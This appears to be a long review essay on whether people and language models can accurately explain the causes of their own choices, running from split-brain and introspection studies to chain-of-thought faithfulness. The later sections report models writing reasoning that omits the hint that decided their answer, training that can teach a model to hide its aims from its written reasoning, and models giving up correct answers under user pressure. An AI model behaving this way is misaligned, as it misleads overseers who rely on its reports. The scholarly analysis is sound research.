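Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains a process that makes up explanations for behaviour from whatever information it has, and he named it the interpreter. He argues that people with intact brains have it too. Surgery cuts connections, and it is hard to see how that could create a new ability to explain things, so the ability was presumably there before. Gazzaniga also thinks that the brain consists of many specialised modules, which can act without sending information to the parts that produce speech. On this view, an intact person is often in a position a little like that of P.S., and the interpreter gives them the sense of being a single agent by supplying reasons for what the modules do.

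The first part of the argument is convincing. People explain things all the time, so P.S. almost certainly had the habit before surgery. The second part needs evidence about how often the speech system of an intact brain lacks information about the causes of behaviour. Neither the shovel trial nor the walking trial provides any, because in both the researchers withheld that information from the speech system.

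Gazzaniga's Scientific American article cites later experiments in support, some of which tested memory. People shown new material usually remember much of it, but they also claim to remember things that fit the occasion but were never there. When researchers tested the hemispheres of split-brain patients separately, the left made many of these false reports, while the right was more accurate. Gazzaniga takes this to mean that the interpreter builds a general story of what happened and then adds details that fit it. One of these studies, by Metcalfe, Funnell and Gazzaniga in 1995, tested a single patient.

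False memories of this kind resemble invented reasons because in both cases the person supplies something plausible in place of a memory or reason they don't have. The result shows that the left hemisphere relies more than the right does on what usually goes together, which would help it to produce a story about a chicken shed. It does not show that the same process creates both false memories and invented reasons, since a person can wrongly recognise a picture without explaining anything.

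George Wolford of Dartmouth College used a guessing game. A light appears at the top or bottom of a screen, in a random order but at the top 80% of the time, and the player has to predict each position. The best strategy is to guess "top" every time, which is right on 80% of trials. People usually look for a pattern instead, and end up guessing "top" about as often as the light appears there. If the light appears at the top with probability p, and the player guesses "top" with the same probability, the expected share of correct guesses is:

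p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, the success rate Gazzaniga reports for people. Rats tend to learn to choose the more frequent option every time, and do better.

Wolford tested two split-brain patients. Their left hemispheres came close to guessing each option as often as it appeared, as people with intact brains do, while their right hemispheres came closer to choosing the more frequent option every time. Gazzaniga adds that the left hemisphere always produces a theory when asked why it is trying to work out the sequence.

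This experiment applies to ordinary people better than the shovel trial does, because people with intact brains perform like the patients' left hemispheres. But the tendency they share is to look for order in outside events. Someone who guesses based on a belief that the light follows a pattern may report their own reasoning accurately and be wrong only about the light. They would then resemble Sylvia, the shopper who was mistaken only about the stockings, rather than P.S.

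*Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* (2015) describes a test of causal inference in which Gazzaniga and Smylie showed pictures of a saucepan and then water to one hemisphere at a time. The patient could infer boiling water when the left hemisphere received the pictures. This fits the idea that causal inference depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but the right hemisphere can also combine ideas. In another experiment, Gazzaniga flashed "fire" and then "arm" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient's left hand drew a rifle, so the right hemisphere had combined the two words into "firearm".

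### How separate the hemispheres really are

All of these experiments depend on information staying in the hemisphere that received it. Gazzaniga has described a case in which he and his colleague Alan Kingstone nearly concluded that it had not. They flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, so his brain seemed to have combined the two words. Then they tried "sky" and "scraper", and he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper, where someone with an intact brain would have drawn a tall building. One hemisphere had drawn its word, and the other had then taken control of the hand and added its own, so the words were combined only on the paper.

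The hemispheres can also exchange information through the patient's behaviour, which researchers call cross-cueing. For example, if one hemisphere turns the eyes or head slightly towards a picture, the other can detect the movement and learn where the picture was. Patients may get some correct answers this way, and may piece together some wrong explanations from partial cues. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere could have picked up something about the snow scene from such cues, such as its mood, without identifying it.

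After surgery, some patients also develop ways to share information between the hemispheres without the corpus callosum. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* (2024) lists this gradual change among the basic features of the condition. One patient, J.W., learned to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation and could then talk about pictures shown on either side. A patient who confabulates in one test might therefore answer correctly when tested years later.

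In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum and found that both could respond to things anywhere in the visual field, in speech or with either hand. The classic account predicts that a patient will deny seeing an object on the left and be able to identify it only with the left hand. Pinto and colleagues argued that the surgery had divided perception but left one conscious agent in control of the responses.

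*Visual integration across fixation* (2023) returned to one of these patients, DDC. He saw two shapes at once, either on the same side of the screen or on opposite sides, and judged whether they were the same. He seemed to combine information across the two sides when the task forced him to decide deliberately, but not when he responded automatically. If that is right, the speaking hemisphere may have more information when a patient explains a choice, which is fairly deliberate, than when he responds at once.

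Bekir and colleagues dispute the idea that patients generally keep this kind of unity. They tested four German patients, three of whom had no corpus callosum left. In one task, an experimenter touched a finger and the patient had to indicate the same place on either the same hand or the other one. One patient, TJ, was right 26 times out of 26 when she used the same hand and 4 times out of 30 when she used the other, which is no better than guessing. The other two patients with complete cuts also did well on the same hand and poorly across hands. Bekir and colleagues suggest that cross-cueing could explain Pinto and colleagues' results. Gazzaniga co-wrote the paper, so it does not come from a neutral party, but the touch results are clear.

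Some of their other results are less clear. NR, whose corpus callosum was also completely cut, correctly named three of five objects in his left hand, which only his right hemisphere should have been able to feel. The researchers attribute this to chance because they put the probability of guessing each object at one in five. But unless he knew which five objects to expect, he would rarely have guessed three correctly, so some information may have reached his speech.

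In the fourth patient, BT, the surgeon had spared about one centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum. Bekir and colleagues expected his hemispheres to share what he saw but not what he felt by touch, but he showed no sign of disconnection in any task. They tested him about six years after surgery, and they think his brain may have had time to reorganise around the remaining fibres. Some earlier patients with similar remnants did show partial disconnection, but researchers had tested them much sooner after surgery, or their remnants may have been smaller.

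BT's case matters for older studies because surgeons in the 1970s could not check their work with the brain scans now in use. A patient counted as completely split might have kept enough fibres to share everything between the hemispheres. But hidden fibres should have helped P.S. to mention the snow, so this possibility is only a limited objection to the shovel trial. Pinto's results are also a limited objection, because they show that some patients can report what the right hemisphere saw, and P.S. could not. For any other patient, though, both sets of findings mean that researchers need to test whether the speaking hemisphere lacked information about the cause instead of assuming it did.

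### When the speaking hemisphere has nothing to go on

Patients do not always invent an answer, even when they have a real gap in what they can report. TJ could locate a touch on her left hand with the thumb of the same hand. Yet when Bekir and colleagues put an object in that hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing. Patients in the early experiments also said they had seen nothing on the left of the screen. These reports left out some of what the brain had registered, but nobody invented an object. Patients seem more likely to make something up when they can see that they have done something and need to explain it.

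TJ also provided a possible recent example of the interpreter. She tried to copy a pattern with coloured blocks, a task that many split-brain patients do better with the left hand. Her right hand could not even arrange the blocks into a square, and after some effort she said something was wrong with her vision. When she switched to her left hand, she quickly completed most of the patterns, so poor eyesight could not have been the problem. Bekir and colleagues call this an anecdote, and only two trials used the right hand. TJ's explanation may also have been a reasonable guess, since someone whose hand suddenly fails at a simple visual task might well suspect their eyes, and she could go on to test it.

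The researchers' question may have encouraged P.S. to give a reason. He was a boy facing adults who asked why he had chosen a card, and saying "I don't know" can feel like a failure. Gazzaniga stresses how quickly the explanation came, but a quick answer may not be sincere, and some of Grassi and colleagues' participants had knowingly made up their reasons. Researchers could reduce the pressure by telling patients that they might not know the answer, or by asking them to rate their confidence in each part of it. Gazzaniga's 1998 article gives no figures on how often patients say they don't know, so the most memorable answers may make confabulation seem more frequent than it is.

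The small number of patients makes this harder to settle. In a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, Myers (1984) reports concerns about small samples, individual differences, and the effects of long-term epilepsy and of the missing connections. Myers still thought the California patients were probably representative of normal brains, because they had little other brain damage and had surgery well after their hemispheres had specialised. This argument applies less well to P.S., whose seizures began on the left side at about two, while he was still learning to speak. The early seizures may be why his right hemisphere acquired so much language.

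The case of P.S. is enough to show that a person can be unaware of what caused their action, give a plausible explanation without apparent hesitation, and show no sign of having made it up. The small number of patients studied is a much bigger problem for claims about how common this is, even among split-brain patients.

Split-brain experiments cannot show how ordinary people usually explain themselves. In an intact brain, the snow scene would have reached the left hemisphere through the corpus callosum, and a person who chose the shovel would probably have mentioned the snow and been right. That person and the split-brain patient could be using the same ability to construct explanations, but the person with the intact brain has better information. To find out how often ordinary people miss the cause of their own behaviour, researchers have to influence that behaviour and check whether people's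 explanations mention the influence.

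## What people can report about the causes of their behaviour

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments of this kind, but they rarely published what participants said when asked to explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered the published results, wrote to other researchers for unpublished ones, and added several studies of their own. Participants seldom mentioned the influence the researchers had introduced, and often denied it when asked directly.

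Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. People know the products of thought, such as a preference or the answer to a problem, but have to infer what produced them. For example, most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they retrieved it, they can only say that it came to them.

People readily explain why they like someone or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson think these explanations come from shared theories about what usually causes such feelings and choices. On this view, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has asked himself why people enjoy parties. The only private information he needs is that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

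### Stockings, cords and pills

Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers are based on one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies. In a study presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

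The study does not show how position affected the choice. If people examined the pairs from left to right and the last pair looked finer to them as a result, then someone who praised its knit was, like Sylvia, describing a real step towards the choice without knowing why the knit looked finer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants in some of their studies may have been right to say that another factor mattered more than the one under study. They also accept that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

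*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper could correctly observe how they compared the pairs and settled on one, without knowing what made them favour the pair on the right. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask "why?". For example, an employer who asks why a model picked Jonas wants to know what influenced the decision.

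In the second study, from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord, but Maier kept asking for another. Once they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically responded within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum.

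Maier then asked participants how they had got the idea. One answered, "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. We would expect this if people judge causes by plausibility, because a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a swinging cord does. This also casts doubt on the correct reports, since the participants who named the real hint may have done so only because they had seen no more plausible one.

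The third study, which Nisbett ran with Stanley Schachter in 1966, used electric shocks of increasing strength. Beforehand, the researchers gave some participants a placebo pill and told them it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks normally cause. These participants tolerated four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame for their symptoms. The researchers proposed that the participants who tolerated more had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

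Only 3 of the 12 participants in the pill group said they had made that connection. When asked why he had taken so much current, a typical participant said he used to build radios and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the researchers described their theory, participants usually found it interesting and thought other people might well have reasoned that way. The theory may be wrong, because nobody observed the step in which participants blamed the pill. But the instructions about the pill caused the difference between the groups, and most participants didn't mention the pill in their explanations.

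People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

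These studies cannot show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected errors. They report that most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### The observer comparison

Nisbett and Wilson propose that a person's report about the causes of their behaviour should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If people infer these causes from shared beliefs, an outsider who knows the situation should explain the behaviour just as well, whereas introspective access should usually make people more accurate than the outsider.

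Suppose that Leila has chosen between many pairs of flats that differ in size, kitchen quality and quietness. From her choices, a researcher works out how much weight she gave each attribute, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). An outsider who knows only that someone was choosing a flat guesses the weights. The table gives two reports that Leila might make:

| Attribute | True weight | Outsider's guess | Leila's report A | Leila's report B |
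|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Quietness | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average error | | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The average error is the mean distance from the true weights. For report A it is:

(|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.1|) / 3 = 1.3 / 3 ≈ 0.43

In report A, Leila is no more accurate than the outsider, and their answers differ by only 0.07 on average. Both overrate size and underrate the kitchen, as people would if they relied on a common belief that everyone wants more space. A faulty inner sense would be unlikely to lead Leila to the same mistakes as the outsider. In report B, she knows something the outsider doesn't.

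Now suppose that Leila's true weights were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, as the outsider guessed. If she reported the same numbers, she would be no more accurate than the outsider, whether she knew her weights directly or had guessed them too. The comparison cannot distinguish access from inference when both are right, so it is most useful when the common belief is wrong.

Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows ran a comparison of this kind. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. People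 who had not seen the file predicted the effects from one-line descriptions of the details.

| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were outsiders (0.98). Most people know that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, participants' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and outsiders did about as badly. Few people would guess, for example, that expecting to meet someone makes them rate her more favourably. The two groups agreed closely even where both were wrong, which is Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence that participants inferred the causes of their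 judgements.

### What the critics found wrong

The agreement is less conclusive than it looks, partly because the correlations compare group averages. Spilling the coffee might have made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, and both might have reported this correctly. Averaging cancels out such differences and keeps mainly what participants have in common, such as a shared belief about clumsiness. Each correlation also rests on five points, one for each detail. For a correlation of 0.14, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.91.

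Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argue that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes so that participants cannot observe them. For example, the effect of the coffee is a difference between two groups, which someone who has read only one version of the file cannot observe.

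It is also hard to tell which participants explained their behaviour wrongly. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share who gave the intended answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs as a reason, and some said things like "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% would have given the intended answer anyway, the word pairs changed the answer for only about half of those who gave it. For the others, the mother's detergent could be the true explanation. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, criticises the conclusion that people don't understand their own behaviour just because they fail to name the factor a researcher varied.

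Smith and Miller's most serious charge is that Nisbett and Wilson's theory cannot be proved wrong. Nisbett and Wilson treat a false report as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and a correct one as a lucky use of a shared theory. Participants who explained their behaviour better than observers would not necessarily count against the theory either, because Nisbett and Wilson say people can do this without such access. They know what they were paying attention to, what they intended, and how they have reacted in the past. These exceptions make it hard to say what result would refute the theory.

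John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), question what participants' agreement with outsiders shows. They argue that demand characteristics, cues in an experiment about how participants are expected to respond, can account for Nisbett and Wilson's data. For instance, people asked whether a messy crib made a scene more moving may take the question as a hint that it should have. Participants and outsiders who are asked the same question may then give the same answer, even if the participants could have reported something different without the cue.

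These objections weaken the claim that people have almost no access to the causes of their behaviour, but they do much less to explain Maier's result. All of his participants who had seen both hints credited the one he knew to be useless.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. They propose that people can report information they paid attention to while it was in short-term memory, the small store of what a person has in mind at a given moment. Participants who think aloud during a task only have to put this information into words, but those who answer questions later first have to retrieve it, and some of it may be gone.

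A "why" question can be even harder to answer, because the answer may be something the person never attended to. The person then has nothing to remember and can only infer. Ericsson and Simon use this to explain the false reports that other researchers had found. On their account, a shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings could never have reported its influence, but might have accurately described what they noticed about each pair.

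Their account therefore accepts many of Nisbett and Wilson's results but draws narrower conclusions from them. Delay cannot mainly explain the failures, because Nisbett and Wilson usually asked within seconds or minutes. Lack of attention explains the failures in the stocking experiment better than those in the word-pair experiment, where nearly all the students could still recall the pairs. The students had attended to the words, but apparently not to any link between the words and their answers.

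Ericsson and Simon also distinguish vague reports from specific ones. Someone who says they broke a problem into smaller steps might be guessing, since people often solve problems that way. Guessing is less likely if they immediately name the steps and the steps fit other evidence of how they solved it. It is more likely when researchers ask for a general account after many trials, because participants have to combine whatever they happen to remember.

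Later reviews did not settle how much access people have to the causes of their behaviour. In 1988 the psychologist Peter White reviewed ten years of research, questioned what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a "process", and argued that a clear test of access is hard to design. In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson accepted that the original claims had gone too far, but still held that much mental processing is unconscious and that people make up plausible explanations for it.

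### Reporting the weights behind a hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) returned to the observer comparison with better measurements. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes in a table. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent. In a third they were real films, and participants watched the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered.

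To find the true weights, the researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the fullest model, an option's value is the sum of its nine attributes, each multiplied by its weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute and w₁ is the weight the person gives it. The softmax formula turns the two values into probabilities of choosing each option, as it does with a language model's scores for possible tokens. Other models allowed for shortcuts, such as using a single attribute, counting every relevant attribute equally, or looking only at which option was better on each attribute.

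Only 40% of participants used the full method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption made people look less self-aware than they were. If someone chose homes only by size, a model of their choices that spread the weight over several attributes could make a correct report look wrong.

The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. These figures are much higher than those for three of the four judgements in the job-applicant experiment, partly because about half the people in the home studies used a single attribute. Someone who always picks the bigger home has only that rule to remember. Without participants who used a single attribute, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between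 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts, if any, they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

The researchers recruited new participants as observers and paired them with people from the first home study and the film study. The observers saw every choice their partner had made and earned more for more accurate answers, so they had a better chance of answering accurately than Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, who had only brief descriptions.

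| Choices | People reporting their own weights | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The observers did well with homes, so an outsider can learn a lot from choices alone. But the people who had made the choices did clearly better, even though they were not paid for accuracy. They must therefore have done more than apply common beliefs or look back over their choices as an observer would.

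People explaining their own choices might have used other private knowledge, such as memories of homes they had rented. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their whole advantage over observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers similar to their partner in age and background were also no more accurate than other observers. The researchers accept that this evidence isn't conclusive, and suggest changing people's choices with a subtle visual cue whose effect is hard to guess, then testing whether people can report the change.

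Nisbett and Wilson could reply that a person who remembers deciding to go by size knows their intention but has no access to the process that produced it. But if that intention caused the choices, the person is reporting a cause, and did not have to infer it from their behaviour. Morris and colleagues' results are good evidence for introspective access in this sense. They also surprised the 147 decision scientists and students of the field who were asked to predict them. Their average prediction for the home studies was a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

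However, the task made introspection easier in several ways. It listed every attribute in a table, and most were ordinary reasons for choosing a home or film. Participants knew from the start that they should watch how they chose. The researchers also excluded anyone who picked the option on the same side in more than 80% of trials, which would have removed people with a strong position effect like the one in the stocking study. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the design for two language models, whose reports were moderately accurate (0.54 and 0.50) before any training in self-report.

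### When to trust a report

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of cause. Participants in the home studies reported how much they generally cared about attributes they had looked at a hundred times. The shoppers had to explain a single choice whose cause they had probably never considered. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to call to mind, and when there are few other plausible causes. They expected people to be especially bad at reporting the effects of position and order, which seem absurd as reasons for liking something. The order of the two résumés in the hiring example is one such cause.

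Training can also make reports accurate. Nisbett and Wilson note that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have some idea of how they weigh evidence, perhaps because they learned explicit rules for doing so. A colleague who had learned the same rules might describe their decisions equally well, so their accuracy is poor evidence of introspective access. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how a decision was made, as long as the person making it followed the rules.

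People can misjudge an influence on their behaviour even when asked about it directly. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. They asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and participants persistently denied that the others had affected them. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a power saw ran outside while people watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. In both cases people seem to have based their answers on whether the influence sounded plausible.

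Asking people to describe a choice before justifying it may work better, as the guided interviews did in Petitmengin and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment. This fits Ericsson and Simon's account. Morris and colleagues found that participants' scores on questionnaires about how well they understood themselves did not predict who reported their weights accurately. Someone who has compared a hundred homes can probably say whether kitchens mattered more to them than size, but they may still be wrong about why they chose a particular home, especially if they picked it because of its place in the list.

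## Three views on whether the human findings fit language models

People can report some causes of their choices and miss others, and researchers disagree about what this implies for language models. On the storytelling view, people and models both explain themselves by making up a plausible story from whatever information they have. On the surface view, their explanations are alike only in wording, because a model's situation differs too much from that of a person who is handed the wrong photograph and asked to explain choosing it. On the partial-access view, the comparison understates what people and models know about themselves, since both can report some of what drives their behaviour.

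### Explanation as completing a story

Researchers at Google DeepMind who wanted to simulate people have given some of the clearest statements of the storytelling view. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library in which language models play characters in settings such as a small-town election. A language model reads each character's working memory, which is made of text, and predicts what the character will do next. That prediction becomes the character's action.

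Vezhnevets and colleagues think the brain may work in a similar way. People often start a sentence without knowing how it will end, which suggests that the brain completes patterns it has begun. The researchers find more concrete evidence in split-brain patients, who confidently give reasons that fit whatever the speaking hemisphere has seen. (They describe the experiments as showing information to one eye, when it was one side of the screen, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

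Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, turn the idea into a general theory of decisions. They propose that people act by predicting what someone like them would do in their situation. In simplified form:

a ~ p( · | φ(z))

Here z is everything the person currently perceives or recalls, and φ turns it into a question such as "What does Alice do next?" The brain's prediction network, p, gives each possible answer a probability, and a is the action drawn from those probabilities. If Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, she will probably eat the apple. If she also recalls that a friend asked her to save the apple, she will probably eat the banana.

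This theory fits P.S.'s explanation of the shovel well, since the snow scene was missing from z and a chicken shed was a likely way to connect the rest. The theory also applies to someone holding the wrong photograph, and a language model asked why it picked Jonas does predict a likely continuation.

Leibo and colleagues ask readers to judge their theory by its usefulness, and don't claim that it describes what people are really like. A later restatement, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), cites evidence that a language model can predict most of the explainable variation in the activity of the brain's language network. This suggests that people and models process language in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether people know why they act, which depends on what information reaches the language network from elsewhere.

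This is also the main gap in the storytelling view. If z includes a trace of the real cause, the most likely continuation may be a correct report of it. The view predicts false explanations only when the cause is missing from z or another explanation is more plausible. Surgery removed the cause from z in P.S.'s case, but the participants who accurately reported how they chose between homes must have had much of the relevant information.

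Chacón Sartori offers a reason to expect models to do worse. Miller, a researcher on explanation, observed in 2019 that people like explanations that account for why one thing happened rather than another, focus on a few causes and suit the listener. Language models are very good at producing text with these features, and training them to produce plausible text doesn't require the causes to be right.

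### Unfaithful reasoning and the interpreter

Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) makes the most direct comparison with split-brain patients. It mainly discusses chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In some experiments, a hint in the prompt determines the model's answer, but the model writes out a tidy derivation that omits the hint. Šekrst compares this with a patient whose right hemisphere acts while the left supplies the explanation.

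Šekrst's larger argument concerns narrative theories of consciousness, which she traces to Gazzaniga and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On these theories, conscious experience consists partly of a story the brain constructs about itself without full access to its workings. Safety researchers want a model's written reasoning to match its internal process, but a complete match would remove the gap between story and process that these theories treat as part of consciousness. She doesn't claim that models are conscious or that the theories are true.

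She also responds to evidence that models can sometimes detect their own internal states. If this ability is unreliable, she argues, a model will mix true reports with invented ones that look the same, much as the interpreter does. If it becomes reliable, the model's reports will be measurements rather than invented stories. The comparison between the interpreter and an unreliable model is a good one, since P.S. correctly explained the chicken and wrongly explained the shovel in a single answer. But whether a model has access to some causes or to none matters a great deal to anyone deciding which reports to trust.

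Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call their comparison with the left-hemisphere interpreter a "speculative analogy" and say they do not claim that language models think like people. They draw it because a model does many things in parallel, whereas text presents one step after another. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer, recognise 24 as a multiple of 8 and do the division, all at the same time, but its written reasoning would probably describe only one of these.

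A summary that leaves out most of a process can still be true about what it includes, but P.S.'s explanation was false because the chicken shed had nothing to do with why he chose the shovel.

Barez and colleagues also argue that human confabulation does not excuse the same fault in models. In critical fields, people can check a human expert's account against documents and other evidence, but they often use a model's reasoning without such checks. Training can teach a model to hide its aims from its written reasoning, which is not how people normally learn to explain themselves. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

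### Which part of a model corresponds to which hemisphere

If a model resembles a split-brain patient, it should have something that acts, something that speaks and a broken connection between them. The table compares the parts of the shovel trial with their closest counterparts in the hiring example.

| Shovel trial | Closest counterpart in a model | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: the right hemisphere | Activations that lead to the answer "Jonas" | Fairly well |
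| Visible action: the left hand pointing to the shovel | The word "Jonas" in the transcript | Well |
| Speaker: the left hemisphere | The network as it writes the explanation | Poorly, because the same network chose Jonas |
| Hidden cause: the snow scene | The order of the résumés | Poorly, because the order is still visible in the transcript |
| Severed link: the cut corpus callosum | No clear counterpart | Later tokens can use earlier activations |
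| Another way to answer: spelling with letters | Tools that researchers use to read activations | Partly, because the model itself isn't answering |

Šekrst treats a model's activations as the actor because they arise inside the model, last only briefly and guide what it does. For example, a model writing a couplet can represent the rhyming word several tokens before writing it. She treats the written reasoning as the narrator. But that reasoning corresponds to P.S.'s sentence about the chicken shed, and the narrator is whatever produced the sentence. In a model, the same network with the same parameters produces both the answer and the written reasoning.

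One could instead treat the network as the actor when it writes "Jonas" and as the speaker when it explains the choice. One system would then fill both roles at different times, which is more like a person explaining yesterday's decision than like two hemispheres. The two roles are also largely connected, because the network can use most of the activations from before "Jonas" when it explains the choice.

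The model also has access to the cause of its choice. P.S.'s left hemisphere never received the snow scene, but a model explaining its choice still has both résumés in its input, in order. If it doesn't mention the order, that can't be because the information was missing. The shoppers in the stocking study are a closer match, because they could all see which pair was on the right and still denied that position had mattered.

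Chain of thought also differs in timing. P.S. explained his choice after he had pointed, so his explanation couldn't have caused the choice. A model writes its reasoning before the answer, and Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on hard problems it needs these steps to reach the answer. In such cases the text helps cause the answer, even if it leaves out other causes.

Restoring a severed link wouldn't guarantee true explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a tool in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards a close reconstruction, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

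### A missing choice and a written record

A choice-blindness experiment starts with a choice, but holders of the surface view doubt that a model always makes one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines telling a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the software always takes the highest-scoring token through "DONE", every run has the same transcript and activations up to that point. When the user then asks for the number, the software draws the answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so one run can give 7 and another 3.

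The runs were identical until the final answer, so the model can't have already chosen 7 in one and 3 in the other. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to describe the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. On this account, a model that explains why it chose 7 may be making up a reason for a number it had not settled on until it was asked.

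The argument rules out different secret choices in identical runs, but the runs could still share a commitment. If a model gives one of two options a probability of p, the chance that two independent runs produce different answers is:

2p(1 − p)

In the earlier example, the model had a 62% probability of choosing Jonas, so two runs would disagree 47% of the time. If the probability were 99%, they would disagree about 2% of the time, and we could reasonably say the model was committed to Jonas before it answered. Shkolnikov accepts that a model may strongly favour an option, and finds that models keep to a choice once it is in the transcript.

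Random selection can also produce something like a swap without an experimenter. If the software draws "Meera" when the model gave Jonas the higher probability, the model has to explain the option it ranked second. Shkolnikov warns against treating such an answer as the model's preference. The model's explanation might look like choice blindness, although the random draw overrode only a moderate difference in probability.

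Wu (2026) also objects, in *Aligning to Illusions*, that a model can check its choice against the transcript. If a user tells a model that it chose Meera when it chose Jonas, the model can correct the user by rereading its answer. Participants in the face experiment had no such record. If they had written down each choice, they could have caught every swap without knowing why they preferred a face. Wu therefore attributes much of models' success at this task to matching or retrieving text, not to monitoring themselves.

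A model that accepts a false claim about its choice may also be deferring to the user. Wu found that models that corrected a calm misstatement often abandoned their choice under explicit pressure, which suggests they were complying rather than failing to find their original answer.

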